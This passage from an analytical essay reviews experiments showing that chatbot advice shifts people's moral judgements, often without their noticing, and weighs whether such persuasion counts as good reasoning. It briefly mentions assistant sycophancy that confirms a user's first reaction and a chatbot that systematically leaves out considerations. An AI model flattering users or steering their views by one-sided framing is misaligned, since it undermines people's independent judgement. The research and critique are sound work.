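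The baseline also helps interpret the American results. Without advice, 22.5 per cent of Ikeda's respondents thought it right to push the man. If Americans start from a similar figure, advice not to push barely changed their judgements, while advice to push roughly tripled the share in favour. The large gaps in the first table would then come almost entirely from people who gave up an intuition against pushing, rather than a utilitarian view in favour of it.

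Nationality doesn't explain why Ikeda's respondents held firm. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found that 37 per cent of their Japanese participants changed sides on the bridge dilemma and 32 per cent on the switch dilemma. The study had 130 participants, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. They first gave their judgement on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded them of it and showed them a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view from five perspectives. The participants read the argument aloud and judged again.

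This was more forceful than a few sentences of written advice, which may be why it worked on the bridge problem. But the figures are probably too high. A move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal, and there was no comparison group that judged the problems a second time without reading a counterargument. Some people would have reversed their judgement anyway, and others may have felt that the experimenter expected them to.

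Older people changed sides more often, 39 per cent compared with 23 per cent in the switch dilemma and 41 per cent compared with 32 per cent in the bridge dilemma, although the overall age difference could be due to chance. In the bridge dilemma, the older people who changed sides also scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. These results count somewhat against the hope that grandparents will preserve a society's earlier standards, although grandparents who avoid chatbots will not hear their arguments. Novelty may also account for some of the difference, because 84 per cent of the younger group had used a chatbot before, compared with only 12 per cent of the older group.

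Confidence was a better predictor of whether people resisted advice than their attitudes to AI were. In Tamura and colleagues' study, people who had found a problem difficult were more likely to change their answer, as were those who were unsure of their first answer to the switch dilemma. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. Ikeda similarly found that people who habitually worry about making wrong decisions were more open to advice, whether or not they trusted AI.

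If that pattern is general, telling people to distrust AI will not protect their moral judgements much. Firm objections, like the one to human cloning, should be harder to argue away than the judgements tested in these experiments. Teng and colleagues chose events that people in a pilot survey had found moderately wrong, to leave room for movement in both directions. But people are often unsure what to think of new technologies, and a moral alarm would be most useful while they are still unsure.

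### A machine compared with a crowd

An experiment in Russia compared the influence of AI with that of a group of people. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had. Of the 165 participants, a control group judged 18 moral dilemmas alone. The others first heard answers from one of three sources: six actors on a video call, a supposed AI that gave brief answers, or the same AI with a sentence or two of reasoning. The AI was actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. On 12 of the dilemmas, all three sources gave answers that most people would reject.

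The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, and considerably more than the AI without reasons (d = 0.80). This conflicts with the finding that advice without reasons works just as well. Repetition may explain the difference. Participants in Moscow heard the machine give one objectionable answer after another, and when it gave no reasons, they concluded that it was badly trained. One called it "a soulless machine". The Americans heard only one piece of advice, so they had less opportunity to lose faith in its source.

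Participants answered both aloud and privately in writing. Among those who had listened to the crowd of actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed markedly from the written ones, so people often agreed in public with something they rejected. With the reasoning AI, only 2.6 per cent did. People had little reason to pretend in front of a machine, and those who agreed with it seem to have meant it.

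Venerina and colleagues infer that AI's influence may outlast the conversation, but they did not test this. Their main comparison leaves out the control group, so it ranks the three sources without showing how much any of them changed what people would have said alone. Each of the three groups had only about 40 people, too few to establish that the AI and the crowd were equally influential.

### Whether people noticed

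Participants usually knew that they had received advice but were much worse at judging its effect on them. In Krügel and colleagues' first experiment, 80 per cent said they would have given the same answer without it. That figure alone does not show that they were wrong, because the 38-point gap between the groups advised for and against pushing could arise if the advice changed about one answer in five in each group, in which case 80 per cent would be right.

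The stronger evidence comes from what people said they would have answered without the advice. These hypothetical answers differed according to the advice people had read, and for advice from ChatGPT they differed about as much as the real answers did. If people had known which way the advice moved them, the hypothetical answers would have been similar in every group. People seem to have adopted the view they had just read and then assumed that they had always held it. They had less faith in the other participants, and only 67 per cent believed that the others would have given the same answers without advice.

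Teng and colleagues' evidence that people were unaware of the persuasion is much weaker. They infer this because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing. But participants could have noticed an attempt to change their minds and still liked the chatbot that made it. It is also unclear what a conversation about cats and dogs was supposed to convince them of.

Interviews suggest that the Russian participants were partly aware of the AI's influence. One who had heard the AI's reasons admitted that there had been "something of a hint" in them but insisted, "Ultimately, this was my decision." The AI could have given a hint and the participant could still have made the decision.

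### When persuasion is good reasoning

That participant's answer points to a fair objection. A moral judgement that could never change in response to argument would be a prejudice. Rawls's method requires people to revise their judgements when they meet a consideration they find more convincing, and it doesn't require that consideration to come from a human. Tamura and colleagues warn that their participants may have been sensibly updating their beliefs, since trolley problems have no agreed answer.

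The objection fits the Hong Kong experiment best. A student who gives the teacher 8 out of 9, hears about the pressures of running a classroom and lowers the rating to 7 has done nothing wrong. Hearing the other side often makes people less extreme, and the chatbot presented only the other side. In that respect it may have been better than an ordinary assistant, whose sycophancy would tend to confirm the student's first reaction.

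It fits the trolley experiments less well. ChatGPT had argued for both answers, and each person read one at random. People told to push and people told not to push can't all have reasoned their way to the truth, and a recommendation without an argument swayed people just as much. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots at least gave serious arguments for positions that many philosophers hold, but the theory each participant came to favour also depended on chance. The same is true to some extent of students, who may get a Kantian teacher or a utilitarian one.

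Students, though, have many teachers who disagree with one another, whereas a popular chatbot talks to millions of people and its developer can choose which considerations it raises. If the chatbot leaves out the same thing each time, all of those people could respond sensibly to what they hear and still end up wrong. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about whether the technology is harmful. Society can therefore lose an independent check on the developer even when individuals reason well. This seems a more serious concern than whether the participants in these studies were gullible.

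Researchers can partly test whether a chatbot persuaded people through good reasoning. They could write strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion, equally fluent and long, and see whether the strong ones change people's views more. They could also tell participants afterwards which answer the chatbot had been instructed to promote, without adding any new facts about the issue. The arguments would be as good as before, so people they had convinced would have little reason to change back. Anyone who did return to their first answer had probably been relying on the chatbot to be neutral.
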